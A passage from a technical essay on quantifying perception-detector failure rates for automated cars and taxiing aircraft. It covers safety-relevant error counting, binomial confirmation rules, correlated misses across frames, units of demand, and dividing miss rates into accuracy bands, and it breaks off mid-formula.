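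An error of either type is safety-relevant only if it changes the safety decision of the planner, the software that chooses the car's movements. The car then either makes an unnecessary emergency manoeuvre or fails to make a necessary one. A safety-relevant error is severe if it can cause a collision in one of the two highest injury classes of ISO 26262, which cover severe and fatal injuries. A traffic situation is potentially dangerous if a perception error in it will cause a collision. For a Type II error, the danger could be a stationary car ahead, and for a Type I error, it could be a driver following too closely to cope with sudden braking.

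To count Type II errors behind another vehicle, Oboril and colleagues compare three distances. An error counts if

perceived distance > distance the planner requires > true distance.

Suppose the planner requires a gap of 60 metres and the true gap is 50. If the detector reports 65 metres, the error counts because the car does not brake when it should, but a report of 55 does not count because the car still brakes. Reporting 140 metres for a true gap of 100 is a much larger error, but it does not count either because both distances are safe. A vehicle that the detector misses has an infinite perceived distance.

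The collision rate of the vehicle is then

λ = Σ λₜ · pₜ, summed over the two error types t,

where λₜ is the number of errors of that type per hour and pₜ is the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error is dangerous. The mean time between collisions is 1/λ.

Oboril and colleagues applied the formula to cars following other cars on German motorways, using HighD, a set of 150 hours of drone recordings. They left out Type I errors, because even at 130 km/h a one-second false alarm could cause a severe collision only if the car behind was less than 20 metres away. For a missed vehicle, they treated a situation as dangerous if the vehicle ahead was braking or the following car could reach it within five seconds. The probability was 0.308 at 80–100 km/h, 0.176 at 100–130 km/h and 0.115 at 130–180 km/h. Weighted by the time that cars spend in each speed range, the average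 is

0.234 × 0.308 + 0.640 × 0.176 + 0.126 × 0.115 = 0.199.

German drivers have a severe motorway accident about once every 130,000 hours. For an automated car to average a million hours between such accidents, the formula gives a maximum of 0.000001 / 0.199 = 0.000005 severe misses per hour, or one every 200,000 hours. Oboril and colleagues round this to a required perception error rate below one per 100,000 hours. Because this rate is per hour, it can't be compared with a miss rate of 3.5%. A detector that processes ten images a second would process 7.2 billion images in 200,000 hours.

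They also tried the formula on a real detector, a lidar model called PointPillars, using 1.4 hours of recorded driving. It made three severe misses totaling 17 frames. Treating every frame as a separate miss, they calculated a severe collision about every 25 minutes. They offer this only as an illustration, since the detector was an academic one with a single sensor and they assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. The sample is also very small, because three events are compatible with a long-run average of 0.6 to 8.8 in the same driving time.

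The method also discounts harmless situations twice. The distance rule excludes many of them from the error rate, because it counts an error only when the true gap is already too short, and multiplying by 0.199 then discounts them again. If all the counted errors happen in dangerous situations, the car must make no more than one per million hours, a requirement five times as strict as the calculated one.

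### Fog and the independence assumption

Oboril and colleagues treat perception errors and dangerous situations as independent, which lets them multiply one average by the other. Fog is a counterexample because it hides vehicles from the sensors and also makes human drivers brake late and hard, so a car is more likely to come upon a vehicle that has suddenly slowed. The figures in this table are invented, but their averages are close to those of the motorway study.

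| | Share of driving time | Severe misses per million hours | Probability of a dangerous situation | Contribution to collisions per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.98 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Fog | 0.02 | 150 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| All driving | 1.00 | 4.96 | 0.198 | 2.17 |

Multiplying the averages gives 4.96 × 0.198 = 0.98 collisions per million hours, which just meets the target. Adding the contributions instead gives 2.17, or one collision in about 460,000 hours. Fog accounts for 2% of the driving and 83% of the collisions.

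The dependence can also make the true collision rate lower than the product of the averages. If the automated car slows down in fog and leaves a long gap, the probability of a dangerous situation there might be 0.10 instead of 0.60. The true rate would then be 0.67 collisions per million hours, while multiplying the averages would give 0.93.

The formula can account for this. Oboril and colleagues give a longer version that calculates the product separately for each type of driving and each speed range, then adds the results. An analyst could treat fog the same way. Errors and situations then need to be independent only within each category. In the motorway study, however, Oboril and colleagues assumed the same miss rate at every speed.

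Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, do without the assumption. They write the probability of a crash as a chain:

P(crash) = P(scenario) × P(misses | scenario) × P(crash | scenario and misses).

The middle term is the probability of missing the vehicle in the dangerous scenario, so the measurement already accounts for any link between the scenario and the miss. Engineers therefore need test data from dangerous scenarios. For a scenario with a stopped car ahead, Salay and colleagues had to use KITTI frames that showed any car ahead, moving or not. They found 1,479 ordinary frames and only 67 from crowded scenes.

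### When the planner changes

Overlap counting gives every missed car the same weight, wherever it is. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) estimated how hard a car would have to brake or swerve because of each error, and found that 65% to 93% of errors fell below its thresholds for concern. A failure rate that includes all those errors will greatly overstate the risk unless the event tree removes them later.

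Deciding which errors matter requires another threshold, which can have a larger effect than the overlap setting. Kaul and colleagues tested three systems on nuScenes and found that they missed 12,656 cars and trucks. When the researchers checked whether a collision was possible under any moderate braking, acceleration or swerving, they classed 2,946 of the misses as critical. When they projected a single path for each vehicle, they classed only 47 as critical. The broad check seems far too inclusive, since about 90% of the critical missed cars were not in the path of the car carrying the sensors, but the narrow one can miss a collision that begins with an unexpected manoeuvre.

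Counting failures by the planner's decision also makes the detector's failure rate depend on the planner. If the detector reports 65 metres for a true gap of 50, this is a failure when the planner requires 60 metres. A planner that requires 70 metres would brake at either distance, and one that requires 45 would brake at neither, so with those planners the same output is not a failure. A software update that changes the required gap would therefore change the detector's failure rate, even with the same network and the same traffic.

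Other software between the detector and the brakes has a similar effect. Salay and colleagues calculated that their detector had to miss a stopped car in at least 14 frames to cause a crash, partly because the tracking software kept tracking a vehicle until the detector had missed it nine times in a row. If the tracker dropped the vehicle after four misses, the limit would fall to nine frames. A company selling detectors could not quote a failure rate without knowing what its customer would connect them to, and engineers could not combine failure counts from before and after an update. Safety-relevant errors are so rare that losing the older data would be a serious problem.

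For a risk model, it seems better to define detector failure by a fixed physical limit and give the planner's response its own branch in the event tree. The detector could count as failing when it misses a vehicle directly ahead or places it more than a set number of metres too far away. Salay and colleagues use a similar definition for single frames, counting only a missed car ahead and ignoring every other error. After a planner update, the analyst would re-estimate the planner's branch and keep the detector's record.

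The limit must still come from the vehicle's needs, like the 1.2 metres in Hawkins's example, and a new planner may need a tighter one. If developers have stored the detector's original outputs and the true positions, rather than only the pass or fail results, they can recount the failures in the old data under the new limit.

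## Counting demands by frame, by object or by encounter

Engineers can easily count the demands on a valve because each one is a separate command. A car's detector may process forty camera images of one pedestrian, although the car has to brake only once. To calculate a failure probability per demand, an analyst must first decide whether to count each image or each pedestrian as a demand.

### What a 10% miss rate means in each unit

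A frame is one camera image together with the detector's output for it. Counting by frame treats each image as one demand, which the detector fails if it misses anyone in the image. Counting by object treats each appearance of a person in an image as a separate demand, so an image of five people contains five demands. Counting by encounter treats each person as a single demand, from the moment the car has to take account of them until they are out of danger, however many images that covers.

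Suppose every frame contains five people and a detector misses 10% of people, counted by object. If the misses are independent, the detector finds all five people in 0.9⁵ = 59% of frames and fails on the other 41% by missing at least one. A detector that fails on only 10% of frames is much better, because it misses about 2% of people.

Neither figure gives the share of encounters that end in failure, partly because people who stay in view longer are counted more often. For example, a camera on a test drive might take 900 images of a man waiting at a red light and ten images of each of ten children who run into the road. If the detector finds the man every time and never finds a child, it misses 100 of 1,000 appearances (10%) but 10 of 11 encounters (91%).

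*AirTrack* (2022) tested systems that look for other aircraft with an onboard camera. It counted an encounter as detected if the system tracked the other aircraft for at least three seconds before that aircraft came within 2,000 feet.

| System | Appearances missed | Encounters missed |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 detector with a standard tracker | 67% | 11.3% |
| Siam-MOT | 57% | 6.2% |
| *AirTrack*, optional stage off | 52% | 4.6% |
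| *AirTrack*, optional stage on | 54% | 3.6% |

All four systems missed more than half of the appearances, yet the best missed fewer than 4% of the encounters. Many of the misses probably happened while the other aircraft was small and distant and there was still plenty of time. The last two rows also rank differently depending on the unit, because the optional stage makes the system slightly worse by object and slightly better by encounter.

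### Twelve images of a no-entry sign

Pai converts a limit per encounter into a limit per image for the runway-sign detector described earlier. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the detector has to start recognising a No Entry sign from 85 metres away. The aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, for detection. The detector processes 12 images in this time, and the software behind it confirms the sign if the detector recognises it in at least 6 of them, in any order. The system therefore misses the sign if the detector misses it in 7 or more images.

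The aircraft's safety analysis allows this on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai assumes an average flight passes two signs, so he halves the figure to 2 in 10,000 signs.

Let p be the probability that the detector misses the sign in any one image, and assume for now that the images are independent. The probability of seven misses followed by five hits is p⁷(1 − p)⁵. Seven misses can fall among 12 images in 792 different ways, each with the same probability, so the probability of exactly seven misses is 792 · p⁷(1 − p)⁵. Adding the corresponding terms for eight to twelve misses gives the binomial formula

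P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. For p = 0.1, the first three terms are 0.0000468, 0.0000032 and 0.0000002, and the rest are negligible. The system misses about 5 signs in 100,000, a quarter of what the limit allows.

The sum reaches the limit of 2 in 10,000 at p = 0.124, so this is the highest miss rate per image that the limit permits. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A detector can miss one image in ten and still meet the limit because the system fails only if the detector misses at least seven of the 12 images, which is very unlikely if misses are independent.

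The limit depends on the confirmation rule as well as the detector. The formula would permit a miss rate of about 0.08 if the software required seven hits, and about 0.17 if it required five. Requiring fewer hits also makes it easier for false detections to produce a false alert. Pai has not yet included false detections and says the present requirements are too optimistic without them.

The units are also ambiguous. Dividing a limit per flight by two signs gives a limit per sign, but Pai states the result "per taxi operation". If one taxi operation passes two signs and the limit covers both, each sign may account for only 1 in 10,000, and the highest permitted miss rate falls from 0.124 to 0.111. The requirement of 0.1 is below both rates.

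### When the images fail together

The formula gives every image of every sign the same chance of a miss. In practice, some signs are harder to recognise than others, for example because the paint has faded or the sun is low behind them, and the cause is usually still present a tenth of a second later. The table keeps the average miss rate at 10% of images and changes only how the misses are distributed among the signs. Where it gives a miss rate for a group of signs, each image of a sign in that group is missed independently at that rate.

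| How the misses fall | Share of signs missed | Compared with the limit of 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of images for every sign | 0.00005 | A quarter |
| 5% of images for half the signs, 15% for the other half | 0.00034 | 1.7 times |
| 86% of images for one sign in twenty, 6% for the rest | 0.050 | 250 times |
| All 12 images for one sign in ten, none for the rest | 0.10 | 500 times |
| Exactly 7 images for 17% of signs, none for the rest | 0.17 | 860 times |

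The signs in the second row differ only modestly, but that is already enough to break the limit. In the third row, the average miss rate is 0.05 × 0.86 + 0.95 × 0.06 = 0.10. A sign that the detector misses in 86% of images has a 99.7% chance of seven or more misses, so the system misses nearly all the hard signs and almost none of the others.

The last row is the worst case. At an average miss rate of 10% per image, the system misses an average of 1.2 images per sign. It misses a sign only if it misses at least seven images of it, so it can miss at most 1.2/7 = 17% of signs, whatever the dependence between images. The miss rate per image would have to be at most 0.0002 × 7/12, or about 0.00012, to guarantee the limit per sign without any assumption about dependence. That is more than 800 times as strict as 0.1.

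Dependence between misses can reduce the share of signs missed when a detector is very poor. A detector that misses 70% of images would miss 88% of signs if the images were independent, but only 70% if all the images of each sign failed together. For a detector good enough to consider using, however, clustered misses increase the share of signs missed.

### Testing Pai's defence

Pai accepts that the independence assumption is false but defends it by saying that he uses it only to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic sequences.

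A development team needs a target for the miss rate per image before it has a detector to test, and 0.1 is a workable starting point. If the detector meets that target and the system still misses too many signs, the team has lost time, but nobody has put an unsafe system into service.

Pai also makes the stronger claim that any detector verified against the requirements will meet the limit from the safety analysis, because random behaviour lies between always being right and being consistently wrong. This follows only if the verified requirements include the one for whole signs, as Pai's list does. The list also requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 and a recall of at least 0.9 on test images. A team that checked only these two image-level requirements could approve the detector in the third row of the table, which misses 250 times as many signs as the limit allows.

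The problem can be hard to notice in a less extreme detector. Suppose a detector misses 6% of images for ordinary signs and 86% for one sign in a thousand. The hard signs add less than a tenth of a percentage point to its average miss rate, which is 6.1%, well within the 10% limit. But the detector misses about one sign in a thousand, five times as many as permitted.

Another of Pai's requirements does apply to the 12 images of one sign together. It limits the share of misses among them to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation, so a sign with three misses exceeds the limit (0.187 × 12 = 2.2). Applied to every sign, this requirement would reveal the signs that are hard to detect, but it would also reject a detector that behaves exactly as the binomial formula assumes, because 11% of signs would have three or more misses by chance.

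The sign-level requirement therefore needs its own test. Engineers can run the detector and the confirmation rule on complete approaches to many different signs and count how many signs the system misses. Even 200 signs would reveal strong clustering, since the expected number of missed signs is 0.01 if the images are independent and ten if one sign in twenty is hard. A test of that size would probably not find a problem that affects one sign in a thousand. Demonstrating a limit of 2 in 10,000 takes many thousands of signs, and more images of the same signs cannot replace them.

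### Isolated errors and runs of errors

In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), EASA and the Swiss flight-software company Daedalean consider what an error on one image implies about the next. The error may be an isolated quirk of the network that changing a single pixel would correct, in which case the network is no more likely than usual to get the next image wrong. Or the aircraft may be in conditions for which the network had little training data, or in which the task is harder. The network is then more likely than usual to get the next image wrong too, so errors come in runs.

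Whether errors in successive outputs are correlated matters because the software that combines those outputs usually makes an assumption about it. A standard Kalman filter, which merges each new measurement with a prediction from earlier ones, assumes that measurement errors are uncorrelated over time. It smooths out isolated errors well but can follow a run of similar errors away from the true value. Cima and colleagues recommend calculating average error separately for different parts of the operating space, because a good overall average can hide a region where the network performs badly.

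Daedalean and FAA's *VLS Project Report* measured how long errors persist. The system takes six images a second during a landing approach. A neural network estimates the runway's outline in each image, and conventional software uses the outline to calculate the aircraft's position. Averaged over the approaches in the training set, errors in five of the network's outputs had to be between 2.7 and 3.5 seconds apart, or roughly 16 to 21 images, to count as uncorrelated. On one approach to a runway that was not in the training set, the time ranged from 0.6 seconds for one output to 6 seconds for another.

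These were errors in the estimated position and angle of lines, not missed detections, and they came from a different network. But if misses of a No Entry sign persisted for as long, all 12 of Pai's images would fall within a single correlation time, because the whole detection window lasts only 1.2 seconds. The binomial formula would then treat the images as 12 independent observations when together they amount to close to one.

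Despite this measurement, Daedalean and the FAA assume "for simplicity" that misses are independent when they calculate how often the system will lose track of the runway. With a miss rate of 10%, they put the probability of losing it over five minutes at 0.016 if the tracker drops the track after five misses in a row, and at 0.00000016 if it does so after ten. They add that a complete assessment would include correlations.

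The second figure depends heavily on the assumption. Suppose that half of all misses are followed by another miss, while the overall miss rate stays at 10%. The average run of misses lasts only two images, or a third of a second. But each further miss in a run has a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.1, and the probability of ten in a row at some point in the five minutes rises to about 0.16, a million times the original figure.

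### Detection frequency and the length of gaps

A car's response depends on both how often the detector loses an object and for how long. Two detectors might each find the car ahead 90% of the time, but one loses it for 0.2 seconds every two seconds and the other for three seconds every 30 seconds. At 15 metres per second, the following car travels 3 metres during the short gap and 45 metres during the long one.

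In *Modeling Perception Errors Towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) studied this difference by connecting the open-source driving software Apollo to a simulator. They replaced the car's perception with a model that passed on the true positions of other road users but left some out. In one scenario, the automated car approached another vehicle, followed it and had to stop behind it at a red light. The model switched at random between detecting the vehicle and missing it. The researchers varied the share of time the vehicle was detected and the average time before a switch, up to ten seconds. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

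The share of runs without a collision rose with detection frequency up to about 75%, then levelled off. The length of the gaps in detection had a much larger effect. Even when the model detected the vehicle only a small part of the time, the car could avoid a collision if each gap was short enough. The miss rate per frame was therefore a poor predictor of the outcome in this scenario, at least for one version of one driving program and for artificial errors.

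Frequent brief interruptions were harmless when the car was behind another vehicle, but dangerous when a pedestrian walked across its path. The model detected the pedestrian in every frame, so the miss rate per frame was zero, but with some probability the software lost the link to the previous frame and treated the detection as a new person. As that probability approached one half, the software could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, did not predict that their paths would cross, and did not brake. Piazzoni and colleagues compare this with the fatal accident of March 2018, in which an experimental automated car struck a jaywalking pedestrian.

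Trackers can bridge only short gaps in detection. *Albireo* (2026), a system for detecting objects in video on small devices, keeps tracking a confirmed object through at most two consecutive misses. Raising the limit to five or eight reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen. Other designs allow longer gaps, such as the tracker in the stopped-car study by Salay and colleagues, which allowed nine consecutive misses. In both designs, isolated misses do little harm, and the risk comes from runs of misses that exceed the tracker's limit.

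Recent work suggests that such runs are common, though most of the evidence is indirect. *Small-Pollinator Detection in Cluttered Field Video* (2026) examined hoverflies that a detector had failed to classify correctly, often because it confused them with bees, and checked whether the preceding frames could have corrected the mistake. They could in only one case (6.25% of the failures, implying 16 in total). *Following the Flow* (2026) measured each small moving target's longest run of missed detections as a share of the time the target was present. Its comparison methods often produced short bursts of detections separated by long stretches with few.

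*TRIM* (2026) offers a weaker hint that neighbouring frames carry much the same information. It describes a monitor that uses the internal activity of a 3D object detector to flag likely errors. Using two frames instead of one helped, but going from two to eight hardly changed how well the monitor separated errors from correct outputs overall. The monitor's design could also explain this result. With the monitor set to catch 95% of errors, eight frames did reduce the false-alarm rate, from 0.826 to 0.774.

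None of these results gives a correlation that an analyst could apply to a pedestrian or sign detector. Developers have to measure it on their own system by keeping the frames of each encounter together and recording the lengths of runs of misses as well as the average miss rate.

### Choosing a unit and converting between units

Safety claims for a vehicle and test results for its detector often use units with no clear relation to each other. Salay and colleagues quote two examples from an earlier safety-case template: that an automated vehicle has at most 89 crashes per million miles, and that its detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

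For missed objects, the encounter is the best unit for a risk model. The event tree for a pedestrian stepping into the road uses one probability per pedestrian, not one per image. Developers will still want results by frame and by object to compare models and find weaknesses.

Once the failure probability per encounter is known, the remaining conversions are simple:

failures per hour = encounters per hour × failure probability per encounter

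failures per mile = failures per hour ÷ average speed in miles per hour

These formulas give expected numbers, which add up whether or not the encounters are independent. If the same low sun hides two signs on one flight, the failures cluster, but their long-run average does not change. The result of going from frames to encounters, however, depends on how the misses are arranged, because several frames have to fail in combination.

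The table uses invented figures for one detector on two kinds of road.

| | City street | Country road |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian encounters per hour | 6 | 1 |
| Average speed, miles per hour | 20 | 50 |
| Failure probability per encounter | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Failures per hour | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Failures per million miles | 300 | 20 |

The detector is equally reliable in both places, but its failure rate in the city is six times as high per hour and fifteen times as high per mile. Anyone reporting a rate per hour or per mile therefore needs to state the assumed number of encounters. The same applies to aircraft. At Pai's limit of 2 in 10,000 per sign, two signs per flight give 4 failures in 10,000 flights. That is 1 in 10,000 per flight hour if flights last four hours and 4 in 10,000 if they last one, even though the detector is used only on the ground.

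Rates based on frames also change with the camera's frame rate. If a car's camera takes twenty images a second instead of ten, the number of missed images per hour roughly doubles with no change in danger. The binomial formula errs in the opposite direction. If Pai's system processed 24 images of each sign in the same 1.2 seconds and required 12 hits, the formula would predict about 600 times fewer missed signs at the same 10% miss rate. Most of that improvement would not be real, because the additional images would be nearly identical to those the system already had.

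Grouping frames into events can also change a result considerably. Oboril and colleagues calculated a rate of one severe collision every 25 minutes by counting 17 missed frames separately. Those frames belonged to three misses, and counting the misses instead would have given one collision about every 2 hours 20 minutes.

Counting by encounter requires a written rule for when an encounter begins and ends and what counts as success. The rule in *AirTrack* sets a duration and a deadline, and Pai's sets a number of hits within a fixed window. Both treat a late detection as a failure, which is right if the vehicle can no longer respond. The rule also needs to cover interruptions, such as a pedestrian who disappears behind a bus and reappears on the other side. If the car has to detect that person again, it makes sense to count a second encounter, as long as the estimate of encounters per hour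 also counts two.

Engineers who score frames by severity also have to decide how to combine the scores. For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues use the hardest braking it would require at any point; an average over frames would hide a brief but dangerous miss. For a phantom object, they add up the speed the car would lose. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) borrows the stopped-car scenario, in which a crash takes 14 missed frames, but classes even one missed frame in the critical region as hazardous. That is sensible for a monitor that should warn early, but an analyst who counted those warnings as failures would greatly overstate the risk.

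False alarms can't be counted per encounter, because they occur when nobody is there. They need a rate over time, like the hourly rate that nuclear analysts use for the valve that moves without a command. A small probability per frame can produce a high rate. A surveillance camera that takes 25 images a second produces 2.16 million a day, so one false alarm in 10,000 images means 216 a day. *A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) reports that alarms based on single frames make an otherwise accurate detector unusable, and its system raises an alarm only after a detection has persisted over several frames. This removes momentary errors but not errors that are dependent across frames, such as when the detector mistakes a statue for a person in every image.

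## Dividing accuracy into bands

Once analysts have decided which errors count and what one demand is, they can measure a detector's miss rate. That rate can take any value from 0 to 1, but a fault tree needs a few states. Analysts usually divide the range into accuracy bands, and the fault tree treats each band as one state. For the runway-sign detector, a miss rate below 0.12 per image might count as "normal" and anything higher as "degraded".

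### Four steps and what each one discards

The analyst starts by choosing a metric, such as the miss rate per image, and a window over which to average it, such as the last 500 images. A single metric leaves out every other kind of error, so a detector judged by its miss rate can count as normal even if it raises many false alarms. Averaging also hides any change within the window.

The next step is to set the boundaries. A single boundary at 0.12 puts miss rates of 0.13 and 0.29 in the same state but separates 0.119 from 0.121.

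The analyst then measures the share of demands that falls in each band. This leaves out the order of events, so a degraded share of 15% could mean one bad season a year or nine bad minutes in every hour. The share must be of demands rather than hours. If an aircraft passes more signs per hour in poor conditions than in good ones, the share of hours spent in poor conditions will understate the share of signs passed in them.

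Finally, the analyst gives each band one harm probability. In this example, harm means that the system fails to confirm a No Entry sign, and every missed sign counts as equally harmful. The estimated risk per sign is then

risk = Σ (share of signs in the band) × (harm probability of the band), summed over the bands.

This last step discards all variation within a band. Two airports might each have 15% of their signs in the degraded band, one with miss rates just above 0.12 and the other with miss rates near 0.30. The model would assign both airports the same risk, although the second airport's actual risk is far higher.

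Engineers routinely divide continuous quantities into bands, but *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012) found surprisingly little literature on how to do this in risk analysis.

### One number for a whole band

The system misses a sign if the detector misses it in at least 7 of 12 images. Suppose an analyst defines a band of miss rates from 0.1 to 0.3 and assumes, as in Pai's formula, that images with the same miss rate are independent. The band's harm probability then depends heavily on which miss rate the analyst chooses to represent it.

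| Number representing the band | Harm probability |
|---|---|
| Lower edge, 0.1 | 0.00005 |
| Midpoint, 0.2 | 0.0039 |
| Average, with all miss rates in the band equally likely | 0.0088 |
| Upper edge, 0.3 | 0.039 |

The harm probability at the upper edge is almost 800 times that at the lower edge. The midpoint gives less than half the average because harm rises more and more steeply as the miss rate increases, so miss rates above the midpoint raise the average much more than those below it lower it. Going from a miss rate of 0.2 up to 0.3 adds 0.035 to the harm probability, while going from 0.2 down to 0.1 removes only 0.0039.

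Nuclear analysts face the same problem when they divide the strength of ground shaking into intervals and calculate the damage to the plant as if every earthquake in an interval were equally strong. Kim and Kim, in *Impact of representative ground motion level on seismic PSA*, prove that using the weakest shaking in each interval understates the risk and using the strongest overstates it, while using the midpoint can do either. Where the damage curve bends upwards, the midpoint tends to understate the risk, for the reason given above. But weak earthquakes are more common than strong ones, so most earthquakes in an interval are weaker than its midpoint, which tends to make the midpoint overstate the risk. In their example, the midpoint understated the risk only for shaking below about 0.086 g, and it overstated the total risk.

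Kim and Kim recommend using the upper end of each interval when there are few intervals, because this cannot understate the risk. For the sign detector, this gives 0.039, which is more than four times the average and could lead a company to reject an adequate system. Narrower bands are a better remedy. Splitting the band at 0.2 and using the two midpoints, 0.15 and 0.25, gives 0.0075, which is 16% too low instead of 56%. But each extra band needs its own data and, in earthquake studies, its own model of the plant. Studies of three US plants used 8, 9 and 16 intervals.

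The "average" in the table also assumes that all miss rates in the band are equally likely. *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* calls this the straightforward choice but warns against it for an interval with no upper limit. A detector's worst band has a similar problem, because a band labelled "above 0.18" extends to a miss rate of 1. If every value in that band were equally likely, its harm probability would be 0.56, but if the detector never does worse than 0.30, the correct figure is below 0.04.

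### Moving a boundary with the data fixed

An analyst can test how much a boundary matters by moving it while keeping the data the same. The invented data below describe a detector whose miss rate varies from sign to sign.

| Miss rate per image | Share of signs | Harm probability | Signs missed per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70% | 0.0000005 | 0.3 |
| 0.10 | 15% | 0.00005 | 8 |
| 0.15 | 8% | 0.00067 | 54 |
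| 0.20 | 4% | 0.0039 | 156 |
| 0.25 | 2% | 0.014 | 285 |
| 0.30 | 1% | 0.039 | 386 |
| **All signs** | **100%** | **0.00089** | **889** |

The true risk is 0.00089 per sign. Suppose the analyst uses two bands, normal from 0 up to a boundary and degraded from that boundary up to 0.30. Raising the boundary from 0.12 to 0.18 reduces the share of signs in the degraded band from 15% to 7%.

| Number representing each band | Estimated risk, boundary at 0.12 | Estimated risk, boundary at 0.18 |
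|---|---|---|
| Lower edge | 0.000025 | 0.00014 |
| Midpoint | 0.00078 | 0.00082 |
| Upper edge | 0.0059 | 0.0046 |
| Average over the signs in the band | 0.00089 | 0.00089 |
| Average calculated for the 0.12 boundary and not updated | 0.00089 | 0.00042 |

Moving the boundary raises the estimate almost sixfold with the lower edges and lowers it by 22% with the upper edges. The detector misses the same signs in both columns, so neither change comes from the aircraft.

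If each band is assigned the average harm probability of the signs in it, moving a boundary does not change the estimate, because multiplying each band's average by its share and adding the results always gives the overall average. An analyst can therefore check the numbers assigned to the bands by moving a boundary and changing nothing else. If the total changes, those numbers are wrong.

The last row shows what is probably the easiest mistake to make in practice. The analyst moves the boundary and updates the shares but keeps the old harm probabilities. The signs with a miss rate of 0.15 move into the normal band and are assigned its very low harm probability. The signs left in the degraded band have a higher average miss rate than the band had before, but its harm probability isn't raised to match, so the estimated risk falls by more than half.

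The midpoints work well here, but largely by luck. Most signs in the degraded band have miss rates below its midpoint, which nearly cancels the error from the steep rise in harm, as in the earthquake example. At another airport, most might have miss rates above it.

Moving a boundary changes the real risk only if somebody acts on it. Suppose a monitor warns the crew whenever the detector is in the degraded band, and the crew, now more alert, notice 90% of the signs that the system misses. With the boundary at 0.12, the risk falls to 0.000096 per sign. With the boundary at 0.18, the crew receive no warning for the signs with a miss rate of 0.15, and the risk is 0.00014, or 50% higher. More aircraft would then pass a No Entry sign without anyone noticing.

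### Windows that are too short or too long

So far the analyst has known the exact miss rate for every sign. In practice, the detector's state depends on a miss rate measured over a window, and short windows give erratic results.

Take a detector with a constant miss rate of 0.10, which is always in the normal band if the boundary is 0.12. In a window of 50 images it misses five on average, but if it happens to miss seven, the measured rate is 0.14 and the window counts as degraded. If the images are independent, the probability of this is

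P(7 or more misses in 50) = Σ C(50, i) · 0.1ⁱ · 0.9⁵⁰⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 50, = 0.23.

Nearly a quarter of the windows therefore falsely indicate a degraded state. The share falls from 34% for windows of 12 images to 6% for 500 and 0.2% for 2,000.

Such false labels can distort the risk estimate. In the earlier example, with the boundary at 0.12, the average harm probability in the degraded band was 0.0059. An analyst who multiplied it by the 23% of windows that look degraded would get a risk of about 0.0014 per sign, 27 times the true figure of 0.00005. The error comes from multiplying a share based on noisy measurements by a harm probability based on true miss rates. The analyst could avoid it by measuring how often the system misses signs in the windows labelled "degraded", but this would require many missed signs.

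The problem is worse in practice because errors on real images are not independent. In Daedalean's landing system, errors had to be roughly 16 to 21 images apart to count as uncorrelated. With the same spacing here, a window of 500 images would contain only about 25 independent observations, and the share of false degraded windows would be about 24% instead of 6%.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a rule against this kind of false label. It calculates a risk index for each of a plant's main safety systems and assigns a colour: green below one in a million, white up to one in 100,000, yellow up to one in 10,000 and red above that. A system expected to fail three times in three years might fail two or four times by chance, and the NRC does not think this variation alone should turn a system white. It therefore limits the contribution of the most risk-significant failure to half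 of the green band.

The equivalent for a detector is to require more misses before declaring a degraded state. If the limit rises from seven misses in 50 images to ten, the share of windows falsely marked as degraded at a constant miss rate of 0.10 falls from 23% to about 2%. But the monitor also detects real degradation less often. When the true miss rate is 0.20, it declares a degraded state in 90% of windows with the limit at seven, but in only 56% with the limit at ten.

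Longer windows reduce noise but can hide short periods of poor performance. Suppose the detector has a miss rate of 0.05 for 54 minutes and 0.30 for six minutes of thick fog, with signs spread evenly over the hour. The hourly average is 0.075, which is well within the normal band, and a constant miss rate of 0.075 would give a harm probability of 0.0000075. The actual harm probability, averaged over the hour, is 0.0039, about 500 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the fog.

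The window should therefore be shorter than the duration of the conditions that cause degradation but long enough to contain many independent images. Sometimes no window satisfies both requirements. For example, Pai's test of 26,393 independent images measures the miss rate only to within half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. At 12 images per sign, a detector would have to pass about 2,200 signs to collect that many images, even if every image counted as independent. No monitor could wait that long before deciding whether the detector is degraded. When the miss rate changes too quickly to measure, it is better to define the state by something a sensor can measure at once, such as visibility.

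### Where to put the boundaries

The boundaries can be based on the consequences of errors. For the sign detector, the probability of harm reaches the permitted level of 0.0002 at a miss rate of 0.124, ten times that level at 0.179, and a hundred times that level at 0.266. These three miss rates are natural boundaries. The probability of harm varies by at most a factor of ten within each of the two bands between them, compared with a factor of almost 800 in the band from 0.1 to 0.3.

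Such boundaries apply to only one system, because a different confirmation rule would move them. The NRC saw a similar problem with its older indicators for safety systems, which used the same thresholds for every system regardless of how much each contributed to risk. Its staff listed this among the reasons for developing a new index.

A component that contributes little to the total risk can deteriorate a great deal before it crosses a risk-based boundary, so the NRC also sets a separate limit on performance itself. In a paper on the AP1000, a newer reactor design expected to have a larger risk margin, the NRC suggests that these limits may be more useful than the risk thresholds. It considers tightening the performance limits but warns that they were designed to limit false positives, so any change would need careful analysis.

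Performance classes in standards are another possible source. IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification published by the IEC (2019), the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers sensors that protect people from machinery. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, propose applying its six classes, A to F, to learned models. The condition is

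P > 1 − L/D,

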